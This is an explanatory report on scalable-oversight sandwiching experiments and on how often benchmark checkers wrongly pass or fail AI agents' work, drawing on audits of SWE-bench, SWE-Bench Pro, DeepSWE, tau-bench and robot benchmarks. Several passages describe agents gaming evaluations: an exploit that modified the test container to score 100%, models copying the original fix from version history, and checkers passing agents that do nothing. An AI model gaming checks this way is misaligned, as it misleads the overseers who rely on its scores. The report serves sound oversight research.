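# Are benchmark checker verdicts good enough as ground truth for sandwiching experiments on AI agents?

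## What is a sandwiching experiment, and where does its ground truth come from?

A sandwiching experiment tests whether non-experts, given some method of assistance, can judge or steer an AI system's work as well as an expert would. It is called sandwiching because the AI system is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. Researchers use these experiments to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors at the task. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, so the public evidence on these methods comes from experiments.

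Every sandwiching experiment needs a trusted record of which work was correct, called the ground truth. AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. Their ground truth is often the pass or fail verdict of the automatic checker in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring AI systems. Audits of two widely used coding benchmarks have found many faulty tasks and tests, and researchers who rely on wrong verdicts may misjudge the people and methods they are testing.

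### Cotra's proposal

The idea goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted researchers to use existing models to practise the kind of supervision that much more capable systems would later need. Her main example was health advice. The language model GPT-3 had learned from a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. People who knew less medicine than the model had to find a way to get its best advice and to tell whether they had got it.

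Cotra limited the proposal to "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple algorithm supplies an adequate training signal. This excludes the board game Go, because a program can determine who won. For a fuzzy task, researchers would choose two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable, then look for a way to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgements. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to reach the same result by some other process. In another, people who speak only one of two languages try to train a translation model as well as bilingual speakers can.

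The experts should not contribute until the end of the experiment. A commenter on Cotra's LessWrong post insisted that no expert data should enter the training process at all, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more. When a system outperforms everyone, there will be no expert to consult, so a method that relies on expert help during the experiment gives little information about that situation. Cotra also noted in an appendix that once a model is better than all humans at a fuzzy task, no group can serve as the experts, and researchers lose their reference.

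### The first experiment and its answer key

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), working mostly at the AI company Anthropic, turned the untested proposal into an experimental design. The full design involves a model, non-experts and experts. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts take part only after the non-experts have finished, to evaluate how far they succeeded.

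Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two multiple-choice tasks. The first task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. The second used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that ordinary readers would count as non-experts. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting freely with an assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters, and a different 100 without it.

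In each group, one participant did far better than the others when working alone (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded both, because someone who already outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert. The results below are for the remaining eight participants.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
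| Assistant alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants and the assistant together did better than either alone, but fell short of the expert level. They were also sometimes confidently wrong. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was correct on 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY questions.

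No experts took part. Bowman and colleagues described this as a relaxation of Cotra's design, "Labels in Place of Experts", in which researchers score participants against an answer key when a test set already has reliable answers. Without experts, they could not measure the best result that an expert could have obtained from the model. The bottom row of the table comes from earlier publications, and its MMLU figure is a hypothesised score for a committee of experts, so part of the remaining gap is a comparison with a guess. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This helped participants learn which strategies worked, but it removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use.

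An answer key had therefore taken the place of live experts in the very first sandwiching experiment. For multiple-choice questions the substitution is fairly safe. The key covers every answer that a participant can give, and errors in the questions are open to inspection. (Bowman and colleagues did find recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones.)

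### How a checker marks an agent's work

An agent's work has no fixed list of possible answers. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, including the record of its actions and the final state it leaves behind. A benchmark's *checker* is the program, test suite or model that marks the episode as pass or fail, and this mark is the checker's *verdict*.

The best-known such benchmark is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,294 tasks, filtered from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, that human developers had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. Jimenez and colleagues chose programming partly because unit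 tests, short programs that check how a piece of code behaves, make solutions easy to verify.

The tests come from the developers' pull request and the project's existing test suite. At least one must be a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes after the human fix. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that worked before. The agent does not see these tests, and its patch must pass all of them. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as the same failure.

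For example, Django, a Python framework for building websites, has an `__isnull` lookup that selects database records by whether a field is empty. The lookup should take only True and False, but Django also accepted other values. André Ericson, in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, proposed that Django raise an error for them. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe a coding agent's attempt at this task. The agent edited the right part of the code, added a guard that looks for values `not in (True, False)`, and wrote a test for the new behaviour. A reader of the patch would find little wrong with it. But Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the guard doesn't reject 1. The official fail-to-pass test failed, and the verdict was fail.

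In this case, the checker ran the final code only on the inputs in the tests. It had no access to Ericson's request, the agent's steps or the agent's account of what it had done. If the hidden test had used only a piece of text such as "yes", the same faulty guard would have passed. The choice of input can matter a lot, because 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the requested change works.

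On Django's ticket page, the maintainer Mariusz Felisiak later favoured having Django first warn about non-boolean values and then stop supporting them in a later version. A test written to that plan would fail any patch that raises an error immediately, even though Ericson had asked for an error. The verdict would again be fail, and it would not show whether the guard was faulty or correctly followed the original request.

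### False passes, false fails and broken tasks

A *false pass* occurs when a checker passes an episode that did not accomplish the task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from another Django task, which was to stop a table's default sort order from affecting how queries group their results. A patch passed the only fail-to-pass test but broke something that had worked before, and the tests did not detect this regression.

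A *false fail* is a checker verdict of fail on an episode that accomplished the task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task in which the agent has to mark a template filter called `length_is` as deprecated, so that using it triggers a warning. The tests check the warning's text against an exact sentence that isn't in the task description, so a patch that raises the correct type of warning in different words can fail.

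A *broken task* is one that nobody can solve as stated, or whose checker requires something that the instructions do not. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The developers' pull request fixed three separate problems in one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often make the described fix and still fail.

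The first two terms apply to episodes and the third to tasks. The `length_is` task is broken too, but it produces a false fail only when an agent chooses other words for the warning. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI also uses "broken" for tasks with tests so thin that incomplete fixes can pass, which can cause false passes. The audit also explains why some tests are too strict. Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change and have no reason to allow for every other correct way of making it, but agents on SWE-bench are free to find different solutions.

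### Three sources of truth

Experimenters who study agent oversight can take ground truth from checker verdicts, expert judgement, or outcomes they know by construction.

In experiments on agents, checker verdicts serve as the ground truth, as the answer key did in Bowman's. Guo and colleagues used them to label 411 real episodes as correct or defective, which would have taken human engineers a lot of reviewing.

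Expert judgement is closest to Cotra's original design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses an expert evaluator who takes no part in producing the work. For agent episodes, an expert would read the task, inspect the result and give a verdict that replaces or corrects the checker's. Such reviews cost money, and experts sometimes disagree.

In the third approach, the experimenter decides the outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues made 34 faulty patches by deleting exactly one necessary piece from a correct one, so they knew what was missing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, a visible failure or a silent defect. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. These defects also passed the study's hidden checks, so a checker verdict would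 have recorded those episodes as passes. The researchers could count them as oversight failures only because they had planted the defects themselves. However, planted faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

### The dispute over checkers

The case for checkers is partly practical. Once the tests exist, a verdict takes only computing time, and other researchers can repeat it. For example, the official SWE-bench service runs every patch against a fixed copy of the project in a standardised environment. A checker's verdict also depends only on the patch, not on the *protocol*, the method of assistance or review that the overseer receives, such as a debate between two models or a list of critiques. An expert who reads the same debate as the overseer might fall for the same persuasive argument, and that error would make the protocol look better than it is. The experimenter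 can keep the tests secret, so having a checker doesn't make the overseer's job easy.

Critics can reply that checkers are least reliable where oversight is hardest. Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks because no program could settle them, and people have less need of scalable oversight for tasks that a test suite can grade reliably. The episodes of most interest contain work that looks right but is wrong, and such work can also pass an incomplete test suite. When it does, an overseer is marked wrong for finding the fault and right for missing it.

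OpenAI's first audit gives this argument limited support. OpenAI examined tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found material faults in more than half of them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened for quality. Without a matching audit of the tasks that the model solved every time, the figure cannot establish that faults are more common among hard tasks.

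## How often are checker verdicts wrong?

Published estimates of checker error range from under 1% to more than a third, largely because auditors measured different things. Some counted wrong verdicts in real episodes. Others counted faulty tasks, or wrote deliberately faulty solutions and ran the checker on them. Even a task with a serious fault can produce no wrong verdicts if no agent makes the mistake its tests miss, so the share of faulty tasks can differ from the share of wrong verdicts.

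### Fail verdicts on computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs much as a person would. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public episodes from five benchmarks that a checker had marked as fail. They sampled with a fixed random seed and alternated between agents or application types so that none would dominate. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled every episode from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the episodes, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

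Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false fails and seven came from broken tasks. For another five episodes, there was too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Fails examined | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
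| WebArena | The agent's answer, the web address and the page | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in the business software ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | The agent's answer, against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. On WebArena, the checkers rejected good work. One agent had to find which of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly but was marked as failing. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into obstacles. One was looking for a place to eat when DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then required proof that the user was human.

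An experimenter should treat these two cases differently. The agent that Google blocked did not complete its search, so the fail is correct for grading an overseer's report on whether the agent accomplished the task, even though it is an unfair measure of the agent's ability. If the other broken tasks were similar, the relevant error rate for a sandwiching experiment is the 10.7% of fails that were false, and AssistantBench's rate drops to zero.

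That 10.7% is a share of fail verdicts. The share of successful episodes that a checker rejects can be much higher when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent gets 80 fails and 20 passes in 100 episodes, and all the passes are correct. About nine of the fails would be false, so the checker would have rejected nine of the 29 successful episodes, almost a third.

Dong and colleagues examined no passes, so their audit doesn't measure false passes. The samples for each benchmark are also small. By the statistical method they used for the total, WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's five out of 23 with a rate from 10% to 42%.

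The reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 episodes that all four labelled, the share ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14 and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based on text logs alone would have understated the checkers' errors.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

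After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run code in each task's environment then examined the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

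The other 445 tasks did not get the deeper review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. These may include tests that check too little, because the filter relies partly on records of failed attempts and has less evidence when a bad patch passes. The engineers and the AI agents differed most on this kind of fault, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents for 4.1%.

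A verdict on a broken task can still be right. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, because the other tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark.

Some of those passes may be correct, because an agent can satisfy an overly strict test by luck or by having memorised the original code. Others may be wrong because the tests check too little. Fails on broken tasks are also a mix of right and wrong verdicts, because an agent can write a bad patch even when the task is unfair. An auditor has to look at individual episodes to turn the 30% into a rate of wrong verdicts.

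### Datacurve's audit of real patches

The startup Datacurve checked SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly drawn tasks, then used an AI model to judge whether each patch did what the task required. The reported error rates were 8.5% for false passes and 24.0% for false fails. Datacurve did the same for DeepSWE, its own benchmark, and got 0.3% and 1.1%. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports 789 episodes for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

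It is unclear what these are percentages of. Datacurve's short introduction to DeepSWE gives the SWE-Bench Pro figures as 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, with no denominator. VentureBeat's wording suggests that the checkers accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24.0% of the correct ones. The overall error rate would then have to lie between those two numbers, but VentureBeat also reports that roughly a third of all the verdicts were wrong.

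The two figures add up to an overall error rate of about a third (32.5%) on SWE-Bench Pro only if both are shares of all episodes. Otherwise, the overall rate is somewhere below 24%. Noqta's post casts some doubt on the higher figure because it reports 38 improper passes, while 8.5% of 789 episodes would be about 67, although "improper" may be a narrower category.

The 789 episodes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 30 tasks, and one overly strict test can reject good patches from every model that attempts the task. In one of VentureBeat's examples, the original developers had reorganised a private helper function. An agent got the same behaviour by writing the logic directly into the code that needed it, but failed because the test tried to import a name that existed only in the developers' version. Any other agent that made this reasonable choice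 would have failed too.

Datacurve used an AI model as the judge, with no human reviewers, so some of the apparent checker errors may be the judge's own. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since DeepSWE competes with SWE-Bench Pro. But it publishes DeepSWE and the agents' records openly, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

Some of the passes in the audit are hard to classify. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included the project's full version history, which contained the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12% of their episodes. A pass for the copied fix is correct if overseers have to decide whether the final code works, but false if they have to decide whether the agent solved the problem itself. The experimenter needs to settle which question the overseers are answering before counting errors.

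### Why constructed test cases give higher rates

DeepSWE's low error rates are plausibly due to how its checkers were written. Its makers wrote them by hand for 113 original tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says they test observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, call them the strongest official checkers they examined, but found that the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to an incomplete solution.

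Zhang and colleagues took each task's reference patch, the solution that comes with the benchmark, deleted one block of edits at a time, and ran the checker on the rest. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one of the incomplete patches passed.

They had set aside seven of the 113 tasks because the reference patch failed or gave unstable results in their setup. Kim's *Auditing DeepSWE* (2026) had run a similar check days after the benchmark's release and found four reference patches that failed their tasks' checkers. In Kim's first run, all 113 had failed because the machine lacked a plugin. Two weeks later, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests from some tasks and moved grading to a clean container.

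Datacurve's 0.3% and the 34% in *Veritas* can both be right. The 0.3% is at most about two of 735 episodes. The 34% is the share of tasks in which at least one damaged patch passed. DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines across seven files, which leaves many blocks to delete, so the share of damaged patches that passed could be much lower than 34%.

Agents' mistakes also differ from the defects an auditor creates by deleting blocks mechanically. VentureBeat reports that Claude models often implement only one of two behaviours listed in the instructions, such as the synchronous version of a feature. The checkers failed those patches. A block that no test covers may contain something that agents rarely leave out. Some deletions may also matter less than others. When Zhang and colleagues deleted single lines, a damaged patch passed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those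 the missing line was a comment or documentation.

A rate from natural episodes therefore applies to the agents that produced them, while constructed cases show which mistakes a checker would miss if an agent made them. The two can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. The natural rate is the relevant one for a sandwiching experiment on ordinary episodes. Constructed cases matter more if the experimenter plants faults, as Guo and colleagues did by deleting pieces from correct patches, or studies agents that try to exploit the checker.

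Zhang and colleagues tested other benchmarks in similar ways. The table gives the number of tasks on which they could run a meaningful test.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What the checker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Passed a reference patch with one block missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Passed wrong work or failed correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | Passed a near miss, or could not detect inaction from the database |
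| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | Gave different verdicts on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Passed a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 | Passed a defective output |

In Agents' Last Exam, one checker for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an output that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

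Constructed faults also need checking, because altering a correct solution doesn't always break it. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers made 133 altered versions of correct solutions, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. On closer inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, and the other ten were false passes. An auditor who assumed that every alteration broke the solution would have reported all 44 as false passes.

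The simplest constructed case is an agent that does nothing. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* (2025) reported that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on requests such as changing a flight booking. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, describe the underlying problem as counting empty responses as success.

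Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the successor, τ²-bench. Its checker compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution doesn't change the database, as can happen when a customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids. On 23 of these, the checker has no other requirement, so an agent that never replies gets full marks.

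An agent that explains the policy and correctly refuses the request has done the task and should pass, so the 38% is not a false-pass rate for working agents. But the checker cannot distinguish this agent from one that also left the booking alone but told the customer something false.

### Both rates in one audit

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of rate on the same checkers. They audited 142 simulated robot tasks from three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. For each task, an AI agent read the instruction and the checker's code, proposed up to four situations in which the two might disagree, built those situations in the simulator, and ran the original checker on them. A second AI model, which did not see the code, judged from pictures of the scene whether the robot had done the task.

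The agent made 568 proposals. In 183 cases the checker gave the verdict the agent had predicted, and after the visual review 61 distinct faults remained, on 49 tasks. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. Forty of the faults cause false passes and 21 cause false fails. In one task, where the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand, the checker passes the robot while it still holds the mouse 21 cm above the stand. This happens because the code checks for the command to open the gripper but doesn't check whether the gripper has let go.

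Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored real runs by existing robot-control models. Although 35% of the tasks had a fault, the repairs changed only 0% to 9.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. On RoboCasa365, up to 12.5% of a model's passes turned into fails. On RoboDojo, no passes turned into fails, but up to 13.0% of a model's fails turned into passes. The total error is probably higher, because the repairs fixed only the faults that the researchers found.

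Even when the average error rate is low, most verdicts on a particular task can be wrong. On a task where the robot must press a bell, one model's success rate fell from 95% to 20% after the repair, because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it. Another model kept all its successes on the same task. An error rate from a published audit could therefore be far off for a different agent.

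### What predicts reliability

The best available guides to how often a checker is wrong are how it works and how many different answers the task allows. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults serious enough to make a task unsolvable. The agent reported such faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, compared with 20.6% for tasks involving agents and tools, 38.4% for professional work, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for AI safety. Mathematics tasks usually have a single numerical answer, while safety tasks often need answers with several parts, which have to be graded by an AI model or against a scoring guide.

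The survey's rates are less certain than its ranking of fields. Its AI agent read only the task files, not the episodes. When Wang and colleagues compared their method with lists of known faults in three benchmarks, only 41% to 58% of the method's findings clearly matched a listed fault, though the lists were incomplete. The AI agent may also raise more false alarms on open-ended tasks, which would exaggerate the differences between fields.

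The type of checker also affects which errors occur. An AI judge can be inconsistent even when it has a list of facts to look for. The judge in MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input, and on 47 tasks it rejected a correct answer that Zhang and colleagues had reworded. Tests taken from a developer's pull request tend to reject valid alternatives, which fits the high rate of false fails that Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro. Tests written for the benchmark can avoid many of these false fails, as DeepSWE's appear to do, but can still pass incomplete work.

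Checkers that inspect database records have the lowest rate of false fails, with none in WorkArena's 24 episodes. Such checks depend on the records being real. MedAgentBench, a simulated medical-records system, returns a success message each time the agent tries to change a record, but never makes the change. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the checker accepts this message as evidence. A pass therefore means that the agent sent a suitable request, and an expert who read the episode would see the same misleading message.

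Even with real records, a checker that produces few false fails can still produce many false passes. Zhang and colleagues added a harmless extra step to correct τ²-bench solutions, and no checker rejected any of them. But on 33 tasks, the checkers accepted at least one solution that was missing a required step or had a detail slightly wrong, and on those tasks they caught only about half of such errors. The audit that gave WorkArena its perfect result covered only fails, so it could not have detected false passes.

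## Do checker errors fall on the episodes that test oversight?

In a sandwiching experiment, which episodes the checker gets wrong can matter more than how many. Even if the average error rate is low, the results can still be unreliable if most of the errors are on the few episodes that separate a good protocol from a bad one.

Checker errors are probably concentrated in the episodes that test oversight. Overseers judge easy episodes correctly under any protocol, so those episodes cannot show which protocol is better. The informative episodes are ambiguous or hard, or the agent solved them in an unusual way. People write checkers with an expected solution in mind, so a checker is most likely to be wrong on these same episodes.

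Audits of coding tasks support this argument in the case of false fails, which are much more common on tasks that agents never solve. False passes show no such pattern. The evidence on episodes that overseers find hard is thinner and comes mostly from AI judges.

### Why easy episodes are weak evidence about oversight

Suppose overseers judge the same 100 episodes with and without a protocol, and give the same verdict both times on 80 of them. The measured gain then depends only on the other 20. This gain is the number of episodes that overseers got right only with the protocol, minus the number they got right only without it, divided by 100.

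Easy cases can also produce a gain that involves no oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts of Bowman's sandwiching experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the correct answer and 5.6 when they did not. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably attract more messages, so this doesn't show that questioning the assistant did harm. But it fits Recchia and colleagues' view that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise deferring to the model.

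A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. MMLU questions have four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57.2%, which is what the participants scored alone. If they deferred on the other 57% to an assistant that is right 65.6% of the time, they would score about 80%, compared with the 75.4% they actually scored with the assistant. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the assistant does equally well on the questions people don't know. Even so, the whole gain could have come from people who never caught the assistant in a mistake.

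On QuALITY, the reading test, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. They argue that the strategy would not have helped there, because nobody could read the whole story in five minutes. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this is right. Participants did much better than chance without help, and the same calculation gives 77%, almost exactly the 76.8% they scored with the assistant.

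Recchia and colleagues also gave 192 participants two-option questions that were hard enough to keep unaided accuracy close to 50%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Participants who saw the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In a longer study, 106 freelancers did online research to check the model's answers on subjects such as surgery and contract law. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

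The same problem arises with agents. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its episodes, an overseer who approves everything is right 80% of the time. To do better, the overseer has to find the failures among episodes that mostly look fine. Easy episodes are still useful as a control, since a protocol that makes overseers suspicious of everything will do badly on them.

### How selection raises the error rate

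An experimenter who wants informative episodes has to select them, for example by keeping tasks that agents usually fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for the effect of selection on the error rate:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of all verdicts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong verdicts that are kept after selection, f is the share of all verdicts that are kept, and θ is the share of kept verdicts that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong (π = 5%), and an experimenter keeps 100 episodes (f = 10%) that include 25 of the 50 wrong verdicts (c = 50%). The error rate among the kept episodes is then θ = 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 25%. Selection raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f.

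Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so the wrong labels in any subset can be counted. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo then selected the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label. By the formula, this selection included about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

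Only 11% of the surviving images had a correct label and a single object that no classifier could identify, which is what someone building a hard benchmark would want. The effect was smaller when selection was less strict. One classifier alone missed a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels.

The problem can occur even in a dataset with few wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, but the strictest selections kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these were mislabelled. Good classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so many of the images they appear to miss are mislabelled. The same could happen to an agent benchmark as agents improve and solve the sound tasks.

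But selecting items that a model got wrong does not always produce a set with many wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of web images that a classifier got wrong. One annotator relabelled 200 of them without seeing the models' answers and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That error rate is no higher than for ImageNet as a whole. The estimate is loose because the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the 60 unclear images.

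A likely reason for the exception is that people picked out clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A after the classifier had failed on them. When Guo applied a similar failure rule to ImageNet's own images without this human step, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. Human review doesn't always work so well. Reviewers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels from ImageNet-Hard, yet 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label.

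The formula applies to agents too, but selecting tasks that agents fail picks up only the checker errors that mark successes as failures. It misses false passes because the checker records them as successes.

### False fails gather on unsolved tasks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

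Tests of the first kind depend on the expected solution. One imports the function `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, much like the SWE-Bench Pro test that imported a private helper function.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full benchmark is faulty. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks, so we don't know how concentrated the faults are in the audited group. If none of the 362 are faulty, the audited group has 3.6 times the benchmark's average fault rate. If about 215 of them are faulty, both groups have the same fault rate.

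The second case is unlikely for tests that are too strict, because a test that rejects most correct fixes would normally have stopped o3 from solving the task consistently. The main exception is memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, along with the version of Django that introduced it. For tests that are too weak, o3's success is no evidence either way.

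An earlier review covered tasks of every difficulty. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. They also estimated how long each task would take. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks.

OpenAI does not break that figure down by difficulty, but the published totals allow a rough comparison. The developers rated 22.2% of the tasks, about 377, as taking more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as possible but ended up with only 45, so it must have discarded about 88% of them, compared with about 63% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks tend to have more tests and requirements, each of which gives a reviewer another chance to find a problem, and OpenAI warned that the screening was probably too strict. The comparison still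 suggests that faults are more common in harder tasks, even when nobody selects on an agent's failures.

The best direct evidence comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, built much like SWE-bench. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Veritas*, audited SWE-Gym tasks at every level of difficulty. Two AI models examined each condition in the tests that check the requested change, without knowing how often agents solved the task. If either model suspected that a condition would reject a correct fix, AI agents wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted a fault only if the tests rejected a fix that followed the task description.

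Difficulty was measured with eight attempts by a small, 9-billion-parameter model. The table compares the share of tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

| How the faults were counted | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved in some attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 74% | 20% |
| Only faults that both AI models confirmed | 68% | 13% |
| Including faults that the researchers later repaired | 83% | 28% |
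| Human labels from an earlier project | 61% | 21% |

The contrast is large under every method, including the human labels. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 45 conditions that the AI models had flagged. Both agreed with the flags on all eight conditions from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of the 37 from tasks the small model sometimes solved. The true contrast may therefore be larger than in the main audit.

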